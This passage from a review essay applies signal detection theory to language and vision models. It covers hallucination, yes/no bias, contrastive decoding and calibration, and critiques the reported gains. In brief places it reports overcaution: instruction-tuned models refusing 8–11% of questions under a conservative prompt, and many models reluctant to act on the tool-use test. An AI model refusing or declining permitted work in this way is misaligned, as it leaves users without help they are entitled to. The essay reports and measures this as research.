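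Cacioli also found that the slope of z(H) against z(FA) was below 1 in all 42 conditions, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84. The evidence for correct answers was therefore about 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for incorrect ones.

Some of the details are less certain. AUROC rose for the instruction-tuned Llama, but the confidence intervals for d_a overlap, so whether discrimination improved depends on the measure. A human check found that the automatic scoring missed 30% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that this error affects every temperature equally, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

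Instructions controlled the threshold no better. Prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answering produced no graded shift in c. The conservative prompt changed c by at most 0.11, lowered d_a by 0.11–0.25, and made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8–11% of questions.

### Stated base rates

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In some prompts, he told the model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

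Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer in both conditions, so c could not move. On average, c changed by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14, but d′ did not change in a consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough throughout, c moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

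This is close to what the theory predicts, but the models discriminated poorly. Many of their d′ values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, where a change of 0.14 matters. Post-training, the study's main subject, changed d′ by only −0.34 on average. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16, so a measured c depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Laubrock also compared the size of the shift with that of an ideal observer, who adds the prior log-odds to the evidence from each text. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

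ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models under-reacted, with average shifts of 0.18–1.40. After post-training, five of the six over-reacted, with shifts of 3.67–10.93, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, stayed at 1.21. Part of the over-reaction occurred because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. It also depended on wording, since the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt named the share of human texts first.

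In the base models, the shift was nearly the same for every text, but it varied considerably in the post-trained ones. Only a uniform shift is purely a change of threshold, so the base models fit the theory better even though they underused the base rate.

### Deciding whether to act

To keep the mix of test cases from affecting the measured threshold, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a test that gives each question an evidence score on a common scale. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The score is how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal:

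ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is the distance from the normal state, δ is the direction in which the tool acts (+1 or −1), and μ is its strength. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier of strength 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU is +2, while a dehumidifier of strength 3 takes it to −5, so ΔU is −3. The right answer is "yes" when ΔU is above zero. The researchers then fit each model's rate of "yes" answers:

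P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures discrimination, and τ, the score at which "yes" reaches 50%, plays the role of the threshold.

When the 44 open models tested answered without step-by-step reasoning, τ could be estimated well for 21 of them, and 18 of these were conservative. Size alone did not determine τ, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had values of +2.18 and −1.10. When the question was changed to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting, the caution of four of 16 models turned out to be mainly a preference for answering "no". The other twelve were still reluctant to act.

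Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold by steering each of four models towards acting, then training an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while a rose only from 0.47 to 0.55, and a did not change significantly in any model. On other benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 comparisons, and AUROC changed by less than 0.02 where they could measure it.

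This is the cleanest evidence that a language model's threshold can move alone. It doesn't show that such a change is typical, because the researchers picked steering strengths that kept discrimination close to its original level. Also, most of the shift on FLIPACT was a stronger preference for the word "yes", whose effect reversed when "no" meant acting.

Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised a by 0.5–1.2 and brought τ close to zero. The rise in a explains some of the change in τ, since τ roughly tracks c divided by d′ and shrinks when discrimination improves. In Qwen3-8B, a rose from 0.47 to 1.09, which alone would have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1. Because τ fell to −0.02, the threshold probably moved too.

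### Training answers and the lean towards "yes"

Most of these text models lean towards "no", while many vision models lean towards "yes". The usual explanation for the "yes" bias is that vision models are fine-tuned mostly on examples with affirmative answers. *CAST* (2026) repeats this explanation from earlier work, but its counts show little bias. On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B had 1,340 hits and 197 false alarms, each out of 1,500, which gives a c of −0.06. On the popular split, c was −0.21.

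The bias is much stronger in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), which tested vision models on optical illusions. The models nearly always answered that the illusion held, even for pictures edited to break it. The paper hypothesizes that unbalanced training data causes this.

Near-perfect hit rates like these also make d′ and c hard to separate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether text models could identify word pairs they had generated. Every model recognised all of them, so the corrected z(H) was fixed at about 2.75. Any fall in z(FA) then raised d′ by the same amount and c by half that amount, whatever the cause.

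Li and colleagues tested the role of training data more directly. They masked objects in images from LLaVA-1.5's training data and in images outside it, and the model did better overall on the second set. A general preference for "yes" should affect both sets alike, so the model had probably also learned associations specific to its training images. Probes on its internal states were at least 95% accurate on masked images, while its answers were 81% accurate. The researchers attribute most of the problem to the final layer, which converts the internal state into words.

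None of this isolates the effect of the share of affirmative answers, which would require training otherwise identical vision models on different mixtures of "yes" and "no". Laubrock did something comparable with text, adding about 2,000 labelled judgments to 20,000 training conversations. Correctly labelled news texts improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. A small amount of training data can therefore redirect a readout, and the effect can extend beyond the threshold.

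### Attention to system tokens

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) call the training-data explanations tentative and propose a mechanism inside the model. The tokens before the picture, which include a start marker and standing instructions, carry little information about the question, but according to earlier work they often receive over 70% of the model's attention. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, the researchers moved all of this attention to the picture and the question, in proportion to what each already received.

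They tested the change on six benchmarks of paired questions, where the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers. Each cell gives the value before and after the change.

| Benchmark | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 0.92 → 0.81 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.3 → 0.3 |
| HallusionBench | 0.92 → 0.65 | 0.88 → 0.55 | 0.2 → 0.3 | −1.3 → −0.3 |
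| NaturalBench | 0.96 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.51 | 1.0 → 0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 1.6 → 1.5 | −1.8 → −1.4 |
| Winoground | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.68 | 0.8 → 0.5 | −1.8 → −0.7 |
| MME | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.06 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 0.3 → 0.7 |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark except MME, where it fell from 79% to 73%. Chan and colleagues suggest that MME depends on a coarse impression of the whole picture, while the others require fine detail that the extra attention helps the model use. The calculated rates point to a simpler explanation, which is that the threshold became stricter. It did so on all six benchmarks, while discrimination hardly changed on five and fell on Winoground. A stricter threshold helps a model that answers "yes" too often, but on MME the model was already conservative.

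The experiment is still good evidence that attention to these tokens influences the threshold. Removing the attention without giving it to other tokens had almost no effect. Moving it all to the question reduced "yes" answers more than moving it all to the picture. On HallusionBench, "yes" answers fell from 90% to 39% when the attention went to the question and to 66% when it went to the picture, so too little attention to the picture can't be the whole cause. Moving attention, like decoding methods that shift answers, needs no retraining. The main results come from one model, and most of the further tests used closely related models.

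### Pressure in the prompt

A user's wording can also lead a model to claim too much. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured this with Ghost-100, a set of 800 generated pictures in which the requested item is missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name, a clock that shows no valid time, or a speaker without a microphone. They gave nine open models five prompts per picture, ranging from neutral to insistent.

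From the mildest prompt to the strongest, the share of unsupported claims rose from 23% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14% throughout. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level, then fell to 0.1% at the strongest, so more pressure does not always produce more fabrication. Some of the paper's averages contradict its rates for the individual levels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

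Pressure changes answers, but Ghost-100 can't show whether it changes the threshold, because the requested item is never available and so there is no hit rate. The prompts also differ in more than tone. For badges and clocks, the mildest prompt asks whether the name or time is clearly visible, while the others ask the model to transcribe it, which presupposes that it can be read.

For missing objects, the fourth prompt includes "When uncertain, err on the side of PRESENT". This is an explicit instruction to use a liberal threshold, much like the instructions in the human experiments, so a model that follows it will raise more false alarms. An automatic check also could not confirm that 83 pictures matched their design, including 22% of those in which a person's behaviour implies an object, so some answers counted as fabrications may be correct.

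### When the evidence itself shifts

A change in c with a constant d′ does not prove that only the decision changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this objection in *Signal Detection Measures Cannot Distinguish Perceptual Biases from Response Biases* (2015). For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like fins make a line look longer or shorter than it is, can change c while d′ stays constant.

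Suppose people judge whether lines are long, and the fins add an amount e to the apparent length of every line. Both distributions move up by e, so the distance between them, and with it d′, stays the same. The midpoint also moves up by e while the threshold k stays in place. With m as the old midpoint and lengths in units of the standard deviation,

c = k − (m + e)

The measured c therefore falls by e, just as it would if people had seen the lines correctly but lowered their threshold by e. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that the theory locates the threshold only relative to the evidence, so telling the two cases apart requires a more direct measure of the internal state.

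The size of the shift doesn't distinguish the effect of an illusion from that of base rates or payoffs either. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, all three biased judgments of line length, with standardised effects of 0.79 for the illusion, 1.16 for stated base rates and 1.72 for payoffs. A different task does separate them. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, people reproduced a line instead of choosing between two answers, and only the illusion changed what they produced.

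The same ambiguity affects models. In Zhou's hazard experiment, a worker and an excavator in the same picture raised the score for "HAZARD" regardless of the distance between them. The scene may have produced stronger evidence of danger, or the model may have needed less evidence to report it. Dong and colleagues' reversed questions can't settle this, because they only separate a preference for a word from everything else, which would include a shift in the evidence.

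Researchers can, however, inspect a model's internal states. When the visual tokens come before the question, rewording the question can't change them, so any effect on c must arise later. Later layers may still extract different evidence from the same tokens, which a probe trained with a neutral prompt could test. If a biased prompt raised the probe's scores for both present and absent cases, the evidence would have shifted. If the answers changed but the scores did not, the readout would be the more likely source.

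Swapping internal states between two runs would show which states cause the shift. Laubrock used this method to trace changes in d′ after post-training in two models. Halfway through the network, swapping the states of the judged text had almost no effect, while swapping the states at later positions transferred the whole difference. In the lower layers of one model, swapping the states of the text transferred part of the difference. The equivalent test for a yes bias would swap the states of the visual tokens between a neutral and a biased run and check whether c changed with them.

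A model could also do something like the reproduction task. An evaluator could show it a picture edited so that the two lines are no longer equal, and ask for the length of each line and whether the illusion holds. A model that gives clearly different lengths but still answers "yes" would have the evidence it needs, and its error would be in the decision.

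## Whether hallucination fixes improve discrimination

Papers that propose hallucination fixes usually report accuracy or F1, which can rise just because the threshold has moved closer to the midpoint between the present and absent distributions. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision model that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe, warns that on a benchmark with many unsafe buildings, a more liberal threshold can raise accuracy and F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for a method called visual contrastive decoding.

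### Visual contrastive decoding

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that models invent objects when they rely too much on language habits and on which objects usually appear together. Its method works like audio-aware decoding, but the second pass uses a copy of the picture so noisy that the model has little to go on except those habits. The new logits are (1 + α)z − αz*, where z comes from the real picture and z* from the noisy one. Words that score well only because of habit should score about as well with the noisy picture, so the subtraction should make them less likely to be chosen. Other versions weaken the second pass by adding a misleading instruction, keeping only the visual tokens that get little attention (self-introspective decoding), or masking objects,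 as Chen and colleagues do. In *CAST*'s measurements, each token took 2.7 times as long with the second pass.

For a yes/no question at the usual setting of α = 1, the new margin is 2m − m*, where m is the margin with the real picture and m* is the margin with the noisy one. Suppose m is −0.5, a weak "no", and m* is −3 because the model can't detect anything in the noise. The new margin is then −1 + 3 = +2, and the answer changes to "yes". If m* were −3 for every question, the method would be equivalent to lowering the threshold on m from 0 to −1.5. It can improve discrimination only if m* varies between questions, with the noisy picture producing a stronger "yes" for objects the model tends to hallucinate.

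Subtraction can also promote nonsense, such as a word that scores badly with the real picture and even worse with the noisy one. Leng and colleagues therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which removes every token whose probability with the real picture is less than β = 0.1 times that of the top token. When nearly all the probability is on "yes" and "no", the cutoff removes the less likely answer if the odds against it exceed 10 to 1, a margin beyond about ±2.3 (ln 10). The contrast can therefore change the answer only when the margin is inside that range.

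### Recovering both rates from accuracy

Many papers on these methods report only accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. If half the questions are about present objects, these two figures are enough to recover H and FA:

H − FA = 2 × accuracy − 1

H + FA = 2 × share of "yes" answers

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. On POPE's random split, the unmodified model was 87.1% accurate and answered "yes" 39.2% of the time, so its hit rate (H) is 0.763 and its false-alarm rate (FA) is 0.021. The table also covers adversarial questions about GQA, another collection of photographs. d′ and c are calculated from H and FA, assuming that the signal and noise distributions have equal spread.

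| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.45 | 0.19 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 0.85 | 0.23 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0% | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

On the COCO questions, accuracy rose even though false alarms nearly quadrupled. The unmodified model was conservative there, so a more liberal threshold added more hits than false alarms. On GQA, the model was already slightly liberal, and the same shift lowered its accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested three models on all three COCO splits, and d′ fell in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30.

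Some of the new hits may be incorrect. The method added about 130 hits on the random split, fewer than the roughly 140 mislabeled present questions in POPE.

The method pushes the model towards "yes" because it subtracts the output from the noisy picture, which leans towards "no". With the noisy picture alone, the model's hit rate was 0.55 and its false-alarm rate was 0.015. It missed many more real objects and reported slightly fewer absent ones, which is the opposite of what the method assumes.

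(The conversion can also expose mistakes. For the weakened pass in self-introspective decoding, Yin and colleagues report 79.0% accuracy and 23.6% "yes" answers on the COCO questions. These figures would require a false-alarm rate of −5%.)

### Two crude controls

Yin and colleagues tested whether changes unrelated to hallucination would work as well as contrastive decoding. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, which only changes the threshold. On the random COCO questions, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 87.6% with the added prompt and to 89.6% with the threshold change, a point higher than with contrastive decoding.

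The forced "yes" also helps to check the values of d′ above. With a wider present distribution, lowering the threshold alone reduces d′, and the forced "yes" reduced it from 2.75 to 2.67. A line through the unmodified and forced-"yes" results on axes of z(FA) and z(H) gives the hit rate that a threshold change alone would produce at contrastive decoding's false-alarm rate. That hit rate is 0.88 on the random split and 0.87 on the other two. Contrastive decoding's actual hit rate was 0.85 on all three. A line through two points is a rough guide, but it suggests that contrastive decoding made discrimination slightly worse.

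### Why the original results looked better

Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points. Their main experiments sampled answers from the model's probabilities, which lowers d′. Their appendix also reports results for greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5 on the random split. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Decoding | Contrast and cutoff | H | FA | d′ | c |
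|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No | 0.73 | 0.06 | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| Sampling | Yes | 0.83 | 0.08 | 2.38 | 0.23 |
| Greedy | No | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | Yes | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.45 | 0.21 |

The method improves on sampling but makes greedy decoding worse. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises d′ by 0.6, more than twice the method's gain over sampling. The greedy figures closely match those of Yin and colleagues, so a faulty reimplementation doesn't explain the critics' result.

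Even with sampling, LLaVA's false-alarm rate rose from about 15% to 22% on the adversarial split. InstructBLIP's fell from 18% to 10% on the random split while its hit rate stayed at 79%, though this comparison also used sampling. The paper reports identical contrastive results, including standard deviations, for the 7B and 13B versions of InstructBLIP on all three splits, so one set is probably a copying error.

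The cutoff accounts for part of the gain over sampling. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% for a mobile phone that isn't in the picture, so sampling would produce a false alarm about one time in 11. The cutoff removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no". On the GQA questions, the cutoff alone raised the accuracy of three models by 1.2 to 1.6 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as about 2.5%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cutoff accounted for nearly all of contrastive decoding's gain on the popular and adversarial splits, but only 1.6 of the 2.8 points on the random split.

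The contrast itself may explain some of the rest, because it doubles the original margin. Sampling from a doubled margin is like sampling at half the temperature, so the answers become less random.

### Whether the correction targets false alarms

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions, which produced 3,453 hits and 257 false alarms. For each "yes", they computed m − m*, the amount that the contrast adds to the margin. If contrastive decoding targeted hallucinations, this shift would be lower for false alarms than for hits.

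The shift was no better than chance at separating false alarms from hits. The probability that a randomly chosen false alarm had a lower shift than a randomly chosen hit was 0.523, with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. The shift pushed 96.5% of the false alarms further towards "yes". The model did contain information about whether the object was present, which a probe at layer 8 could detect with an AUROC of 0.96. The test was also sensitive enough to find an effect, since an artificial shift built from a probe's output scored about 0.88.

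Self-introspective decoding scored 0.691 on the same test. Bendre and colleagues discount this score because the method pushed both groups towards "yes", by an average of 3.11 for hits and 1.61 for false alarms. That is not a good reason, because the larger push for hits widens the gap between the groups, and a stricter threshold could then remove the extra false alarms. A better reason is that the shift, m − m*, includes the original margin, m. If m* were the same for every question, the shift would rank the answers exactly as m does and could score well above 0.5 without adding any information. A more direct test would compare the AUROC of 2m − m* with that of m.

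The researchers' next control comes close to that. On the 9,000 questions, greedy decoding was 85.5% accurate with a 5.7% false-alarm rate, and visual contrastive decoding was 85.0% accurate with a 13.2% false-alarm rate. Adding 0.84 to every margin, regardless of the picture, raised accuracy to 86.9%. They chose that constant on the same questions, which favours it slightly. But when they replaced each question's shift with visual contrastive decoding's average shift of 1.23, accuracy was still 86.5%. The variation between questions, the only part of the method that could improve discrimination, therefore lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

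They also tested captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with the picture's labels. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, contrast and cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

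The cutoff did better without the contrast in all three models, and greedy decoding did best. Replacing the contrast with random noise of similar size gave 51.4% for LLaVA. Noise can't plausibly reduce hallucination, so the two-point difference between this result and the cutoff alone is probably due to chance.

Bendre and colleagues attribute the captioning gains to the cutoff, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. At the usual β of 0.1, however, vocabulary overlap with LLaVA's greedy answers rose only from 0.34 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing very improbable words may help whether or not the text resembles greedy output.

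Self-introspective decoding is a partial exception. For LLaVA, it lowered the share of captions with invented objects to 51.8%, slightly below the share with the cutoff alone. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, it raised the scores of 59% of tokens naming real objects and lowered the scores of 61% of tokens naming invented ones. It did worse than the cutoff alone on the other two models.

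### Later methods and newer models

Proponents had noticed before these critiques that the benefits were uneven. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared several ways of altering the second picture. One used an image editor to insert the object named in the question. This helped InstructBLIP the most but hardly helped LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. A shift in threshold could explain the difference. With the object inserted, the second pass should lean towards "yes", so subtracting it should push the answer towards "no". That would help InstructBLIP, which answers "yes" too readily, but not LLaVA-1.5, which was conservative in most of these tests.

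Lee and colleagues concluded that no single alteration suits every model, so they combined several. If the threshold account is right, adjusting each model's threshold would be simpler and need only one pass.

Researchers have continued to propose contrastive methods since the 2025 critique. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) contrasts the vision encoder's last layer with its first. Compared with plain sampling, this improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's discrimination on the random split, raising its hit rate from 0.73 to 0.74 and lowering its false-alarm rate from 0.06 to 0.03. But accuracy was 85.8%, below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues measured for the unmodified model with greedy decoding. It was also lower than with greedy decoding on the other two splits. The comparison is reasonably fair because the sampling baselines in the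 two lines of work are almost identical.

*Revisit What You See* (2025) reports results for newer models with greedy decoding. Visual contrastive decoding lowered InternVL3-8B's hit rate on the random split from 0.92 to 0.90 and raised its false-alarm rate from 0.025 to 0.041. Because both rates got worse, discrimination declined whatever the shapes of the distributions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was so conservative at baseline that it had only about three false alarms in 1,500 absent cases. Visual contrastive decoding added about 20 hits and six false alarms, and accuracy rose by half a point.

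### When d′ rises without better discrimination

Fixes that only make a model stricter can also appear to improve discrimination, because d′ can rise with the threshold when the evidence for true and false claims has unequal spread. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to POPE's adversarial questions. Several used CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. All nine reduced both hits and false alarms, and none improved on the original F1 of 82.2%.

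With the nine fixes, d′ rose from 1.95 to between 2.03 and 2.17. But one of them, "uniform suppression", reached 2.14 even though it can't improve discrimination, since it apparently lowers the score for "yes" by the same amount on every question. The other eight lie on or just below the line that joins the unmodified and uniformly suppressed results on axes of z(FA) and z(H). The information from the pictures therefore seems to have added nothing.

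This matters for *CAST*, one of the more promising fixes. *CAST* identifies attention heads that behave differently when the model is asked to describe a picture than when it is asked another kind of question. It then adds a fixed vector to the outputs of 100 such heads, so that the model processes every question more like a request for a description. The method needs no second pass. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, out of 1,500 questions of each type.

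| Foils | Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Unmodified | 1,340 | 197 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random | CAST | 1,290 | 83 | 2.68 | 0.26 |
| Popular | Unmodified | 1,360 | 274 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular | CAST | 1,277 | 120 | 2.45 | 0.18 |

With CAST, false alarms fall by more than half, but hits also fall by 50 to 83, and the threshold becomes clearly stricter. On the popular split, CAST has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08. At that false-alarm rate, a stricter threshold alone would have given a hit rate of 0.79 if the present and absent distributions were equally wide. It would have given 0.84 if the present distribution were 1.6 times as wide as the absent one, as in the margins that Jayakumar and Thilak recorded, and 0.86 with the slope implied by their uniform suppression. The hit-rate gain beyond the effect of a stricter threshold could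 therefore be anywhere from nothing to six points on the popular split. On the random split it is about two to eight points, so discrimination probably improved somewhat there.

The headline figures are less reliable. *CAST* reports a 6.4-point accuracy gain on the popular split, from 81.9% to 88.3%, but the counts above imply a gain of only 2.4 points, from 86.2% to 88.6%. The lower baseline matches the sampling result of Leng and colleagues to two decimal places on all three splits, so it was probably copied from their paper. *CAST* also tuned its steering strength and number of heads on POPE itself.

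The captions are better evidence for *CAST*. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%. A stricter threshold would normally reduce both. Sampling can't explain much of the fall either, since 50.0% of captions still had an invented object when Bendre and colleagues tested the same model with greedy decoding.

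### Fixes that retrain the model

Retraining could do more than a change in decoding, because it can change the evidence the model extracts from the picture. *VES-RFT*, by Hou, Li and colleagues, rewards a model during training when the picture affects how certain it is, and when the objects it names pass an automatic check against the picture. The paper reports that POPE accuracy rose by 4.92% for LLaVA-7B and that the share of captions with invented objects fell by 12.8 points. Neither figure distinguishes better discrimination from a change of threshold. In the appendix of Leng and colleagues, switching from sampling to greedy decoding alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by nearly four points. A model can also invent fewer objects by naming fewer objects overall.

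*CAST* compares its method with HADPO and HALVA, two earlier retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but gives only their accuracy on POPE. On the random split they scored 86.0% and 86.4%, which is higher than the unmodified model's 83.3% with sampling but lower than its 87.1% with greedy decoding. The retrained models might also do better with greedy decoding, so these results don't show that the training failed.

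### What a paper would need to report

A paper that claims better discrimination should give the counts of hits and false alarms for each split, before and after the change, using greedy decoding both times. If hits rise and false alarms fall, the claim doesn't depend on any assumption about the distributions. With 1,500 questions of each type and rates like those in *CAST*, d′ has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.1 between two separate sets of questions could easily be due to chance.

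If a fix moves the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction, researchers need to compare the modified and unmodified models at the same false-alarm rate. They can use separate questions to choose a constant that, when added to the unmodified model's margins, makes its false-alarm rate equal to the modified model's. Any remaining difference in hit rate is due to discrimination. Comparing the AUROC of the margins before and after the fix covers all thresholds at once, but a fix could help at the threshold people use and hurt at others.

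Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones. This is useful because accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. Bendre and colleagues recommend comparing methods that alter the logits with controls that have no useful structure, such as the random noise they used.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* adds up the raw counts for all species and computes a single d′. If a model's threshold differs between species, this pooled d′ is usually lower than the d′ within each species. A fix that only made the thresholds more alike would then raise the pooled d′ without improving discrimination within any species, so papers should also report d′ for each category.

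## Confidence, calibration and ranking

Judging whether a picture contains a chair is a different task from judging whether one's own answer is correct. A good yes/no margin for the first task is higher when there is a chair. Good confidence for the second task is higher when the answer is correct, whether it is "yes" or "no", so confidence depends on how far the margin lies from the threshold in either direction.

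Detection theory also applies to the second task if correct answers count as signal and wrong ones as noise, as in Cacioli's temperature study. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this approach to measure the AUROC over answers, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The AUROC for separating a model's correct answers from its wrong ones by confidence depends partly on how well the model tells pictures apart. Suppose an observer has normal distributions of equal variance and a threshold at the midpoint, and its confidence is the distance from that threshold. If d′ is 2, the AUROC is 0.92 for telling pictures apart and 0.80 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. If d′ is 1, these fall to 0.76 and 0.66. A model with poor vision will therefore seem to be a poor judge of its own answers even if its confidence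 uses all the evidence it has.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to show the same relationship between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. For example, if a model has a d′ of 2 and a central threshold but an AUROC over answers of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1 and its M-ratio about 0.5. Its confidence then reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

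Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so it suits yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair?" but not captions or open questions. Cacioli used the M-ratio for open factual questions but later withdrew it, because the calculation forces the ratio close to 1 on such questions. Cacioli replaced it with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, which was 15–30% in four text models. These measures also depend on correct scoring. An automatic scorer had missed up to 53% of a model's correct answers, and after Cacioli fixed it, Mistral-7B fell from first to third among the four models.

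### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose Model D answers 100 questions about chairs, gets 80 right, and gives 80% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy is also 80%, so its ECE is 0. But its right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so confidence can't rank right answers above wrong ones, and its AUROC over answers is 0.5.

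Model E, adapted from an example by Cacioli, gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, much worse than D's. But its AUROC is 1, so its confidence would help a user find the errors, while D's would not.

Real models come close to D. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to state its confidence on CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes made of simple shapes. The model was right 92% of the time and had an ECE of 0.025 but an AUROC of 0.517. After they retrained it, its AUROC rose to 0.797, while its ECE worsened slightly to 0.035. Someone who compared only the ECEs would have preferred the original model. Cacioli's earlier temperature study also found differences in text models that calibration measures do not show.

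### What recalibration can and can't repair

Recalibration uses a fitted formula to convert a model's scores into better probabilities. A strictly increasing formula keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged and can't improve discrimination.

Consider again the kitchens with average margins of +3 with a chair and +1 without, a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and equal numbers of both. By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds of a chair at margin m are

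½(m − 1)² − ½(m − 3)² = 2m − 4

At a margin of m = 1, the model assigns a chair a probability of 73%, but the correct probability is 12%. Replacing m with 2m − 4 corrects the probabilities and moves the threshold from m = 0 to m = 2. This makes the model identical to Model A and leaves its d′ at 2.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, only divides the margin m by a fitted positive constant T. Dividing by T makes probabilities more or less extreme but can't move this threshold, because m/T has the same sign as m. Unlike the temperature in Cacioli's earlier experiment, it rescales scores the model has already produced, so it can't change a written answer.

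A correction fitted on one kind of picture can also make calibration worse on another. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) fitted a T of 0.5 on clear photographs of food, where Qwen2-VL-2B was right 99% of the time but gave about 90% confidence. This T doubles the log-odds, which raises 90% confidence to about 99%, and the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, accuracy was 22%, but the model still gave 87% confidence. The same correction raised this to about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

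### Token probability and stated confidence

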